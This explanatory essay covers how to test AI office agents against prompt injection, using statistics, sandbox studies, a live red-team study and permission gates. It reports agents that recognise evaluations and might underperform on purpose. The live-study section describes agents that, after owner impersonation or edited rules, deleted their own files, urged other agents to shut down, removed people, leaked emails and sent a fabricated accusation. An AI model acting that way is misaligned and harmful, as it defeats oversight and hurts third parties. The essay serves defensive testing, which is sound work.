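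False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless output on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. At its normal setting, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. A company can therefore use a closed test to estimate roughly how much a detector will interrupt harmless work, though it learns less about what the detector will catch. Liu used only fixed attacks and treats the detection rates as upper limits.

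The harness changes results as well. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models through 40 long command-line tasks in sealed containers. The attack success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. It tended to be higher for models that took more steps on ordinary tasks. *INFUSE* therefore reports the task, the harness and the step budget alongside the model's name. A company that runs the same model in its own harness should not expect the same figure.

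### What a clean record can prove

If 300 independent attempts against the office agent all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01.

Even a very low attack success rate can matter when an agent handles a busy mailbox. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If that were an agent's true rate, there would be about a 22% chance that no attack succeeded in the 300-attempt test (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). In 1,000 attempts during live use, the chance of at least one success would be about 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). To bring that chance down to 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and the tester would need roughly 58,000 attempts with no successes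 to show it.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations give way almost at once while others hold for a long time. When CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, practically all of the attacks would have worked at least once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where success was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time after ten and 99% after 100.

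So an attacker gains less from repetition than the simple formula predicts. The tester also learns less from it, since 300 attempts made up of ten tickets sent 30 times each are mainly evidence about ten tickets. An average success rate also hides how much harm each task would do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, and a low success rate on the ransom task would matter more than a high one on the email task.

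Even when correct, these calculations cover only the tested attacks. The 300 attempts are a sample of the attacks the tester thought of, and an attacker can use any other that works. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that arrived in tool output, which puts the upper bound on their success rate at about 0.7%. The same text in tool descriptions succeeded in 107 of 403 attempts, or 27%. Gemini 4 Argon's 100 clean scenarios against the weaker attackers would give a bound of about 3%, but the stronger attacker's success rate reached 34%.

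### An agent that can tell it is in a test

An agent may also behave differently in a closed environment because it can tell that it is in one. UK AISI put the agent OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes with almost no outside access and asked it to find out where it was and why. The agent identified the institute from small traces left in the system and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Staff removed clues after each round, but the agent kept finding others. Removing everything may not help, because an empty environment is also a clue.

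The institute had told the agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can work out, but not how often one does so while writing a supplier report. Still, an agent that suspects a test might treat the planted ticket more warily than it would in ordinary work, and the tester would then underestimate the risk. It might also deliberately perform badly to seem less capable. Or it might decide that the supplier and the money are imaginary and that paying does no harm, which would raise the measured rate. The institute could not rule out a similar belief in its own incident on the open internet. Since the error can go either way, the tester cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin.

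The agent should have less reason to single out the ticket containing the attack if it sits among several hundred ordinary ones, with the small mistakes and old arguments of a real office. The tester can also run the same attack in a bare environment and a realistic one. Different results would suggest that the surroundings affect the agent's behaviour, but equal results would not show that the agent believed either environment was real.

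### What a live study found

Most official testers accept some loss of realism. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, France, Kenya and other countries tested AI agents for fraud and data leaks. The participants simulated every tool's actions to avoid unexpected effects on the real world.

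In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents access to a chat server, and gave each one its own email account, lasting memory and control of a virtual machine. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches.

Some of these would have been hard to find with a fixed list of attacks. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner by changing their display name, and the agent detected this because the underlying account number had not changed. When someone tried the same trick in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts, it accepted the false owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. A tester who stopped before this last attempt would have recorded that the agent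 could handle impersonation.

Another attack could not have happened in a hermetic environment, where every document is fixed for the length of the run. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a harmless set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher then edited the rules. The agent later followed the new version, tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server.

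The agents also resisted a good deal of manipulation. One refused more than 14 variations on a fake administrator's command, and another warned a fellow agent that the same researcher was making a suspicious request to both of them. Two agents rejected a message saying that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled.

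These results don't give a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues set out to show that weaknesses existed, did not record every failed attempt, and upgraded the agents' software partway through. Nobody could use the study to decide which of the two models is safer, or to check next year whether things have improved.

It also affected people. One agent published the names of six researchers without asking them, and gave a researcher who had no authority over it a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. In a follow-up after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner got the agent to send a fabricated accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. Participants in the study were among the recipients. If the office agent did the same, the accusation would go to suppliers, who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

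### Permission checks outside the model

Before connecting an agent to live systems, a company can limit what the agent could do if someone manipulated it. In Boots's experiments, a gate outside the model blocked every unapproved release. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a more general system of this kind, on AgentDojo with a small open model. Before each tool call, Progent checks the tool's name and the values passed to it against a list of rules, and blocks any call the rules do not allow.

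Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at its weakest part, the language model that drafts and updates the rules, and the attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly relied on the model, or a second model, to recognise an attack. A fixed rule may be harder to get around, because an attacker has to reach the goal using only actions the rule permits.

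The evidence is still limited. The researchers, who work for a company that builds such tools, tried one handwritten attack, and its gentler wording may simply have persuaded the agent less. With the protection, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls.

Such checks cannot cover everything either. If the agent's job is to read invoices and pay them, the rules have to let it act on text from outside. Rules about actions also don't restrict what the agent writes. The office agent could obey every rule and still report that finance had approved the invoice, and the user might then pay it.

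### Opening access in stages

Sealed tests are safe and repeatable, but they cover only what the tester thought of. Problems the tester didn't foresee can appear in live testing, where they can harm other people. Staged testing starts in a sealed environment and gradually widens the agent's access.

The sealed stage should include adaptive attackers as well as fixed attacks. Even in isolation, a tester can put an attacking model inside the closed environment and let it try every channel the real office has. Kurakin and colleagues similarly attacked agents that had only simulated tools. Fixed attacks remain useful for comparing one version with the next.

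In the next stage, the office agent might use a real mail server but correspond only with people who have agreed to take part. A person must approve messages to anyone else, the accounts desk is a dummy, and staff watch the runs live and can stop them. Outsiders can join the testing at this stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bug bounty that offered payment for prompt injections against agent harnesses already in commercial use. Participants bring ideas that the testers did not have, and if the accounts are dummies, a successful attack costs the testers only the prize money.

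After that, the company could connect a few real suppliers, with the payment gate switched on, and add more if nothing goes wrong. When an attack succeeds, the tester can reproduce it in the sealed environment with everything else held constant and find out which part of the system failed to stop it.

A pilot that sees no attacks is weak evidence that wider use will be safe, because criminals have little reason to spend effort on an agent that talks to five suppliers and cannot move money. They may attack only once it can move money. Monitoring also tends to catch an attack after the agent has acted, so people outside the pilot still bear some risk. Thorough testing is expensive because 100 scenarios with 320 tries each can require as many as 32,000 attempts for a single model.

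The company has to repeat some of this testing whenever the model changes, including when a provider switches an existing model name to a new release. Against the strongest attacker in the Google DeepMind study, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios, while its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 31%. The company also needs to repeat at least the sealed tests when it introduces a new system prompt, tool or memory system.

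A frozen model still needs retesting because attackers keep changing. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted manipulation in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself, but in 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A company that had pinned Gemini 3.8 Flash would have seen no change in the model's weights, and an attacker with access to the same version could have practised on it for as long as the company kept it.
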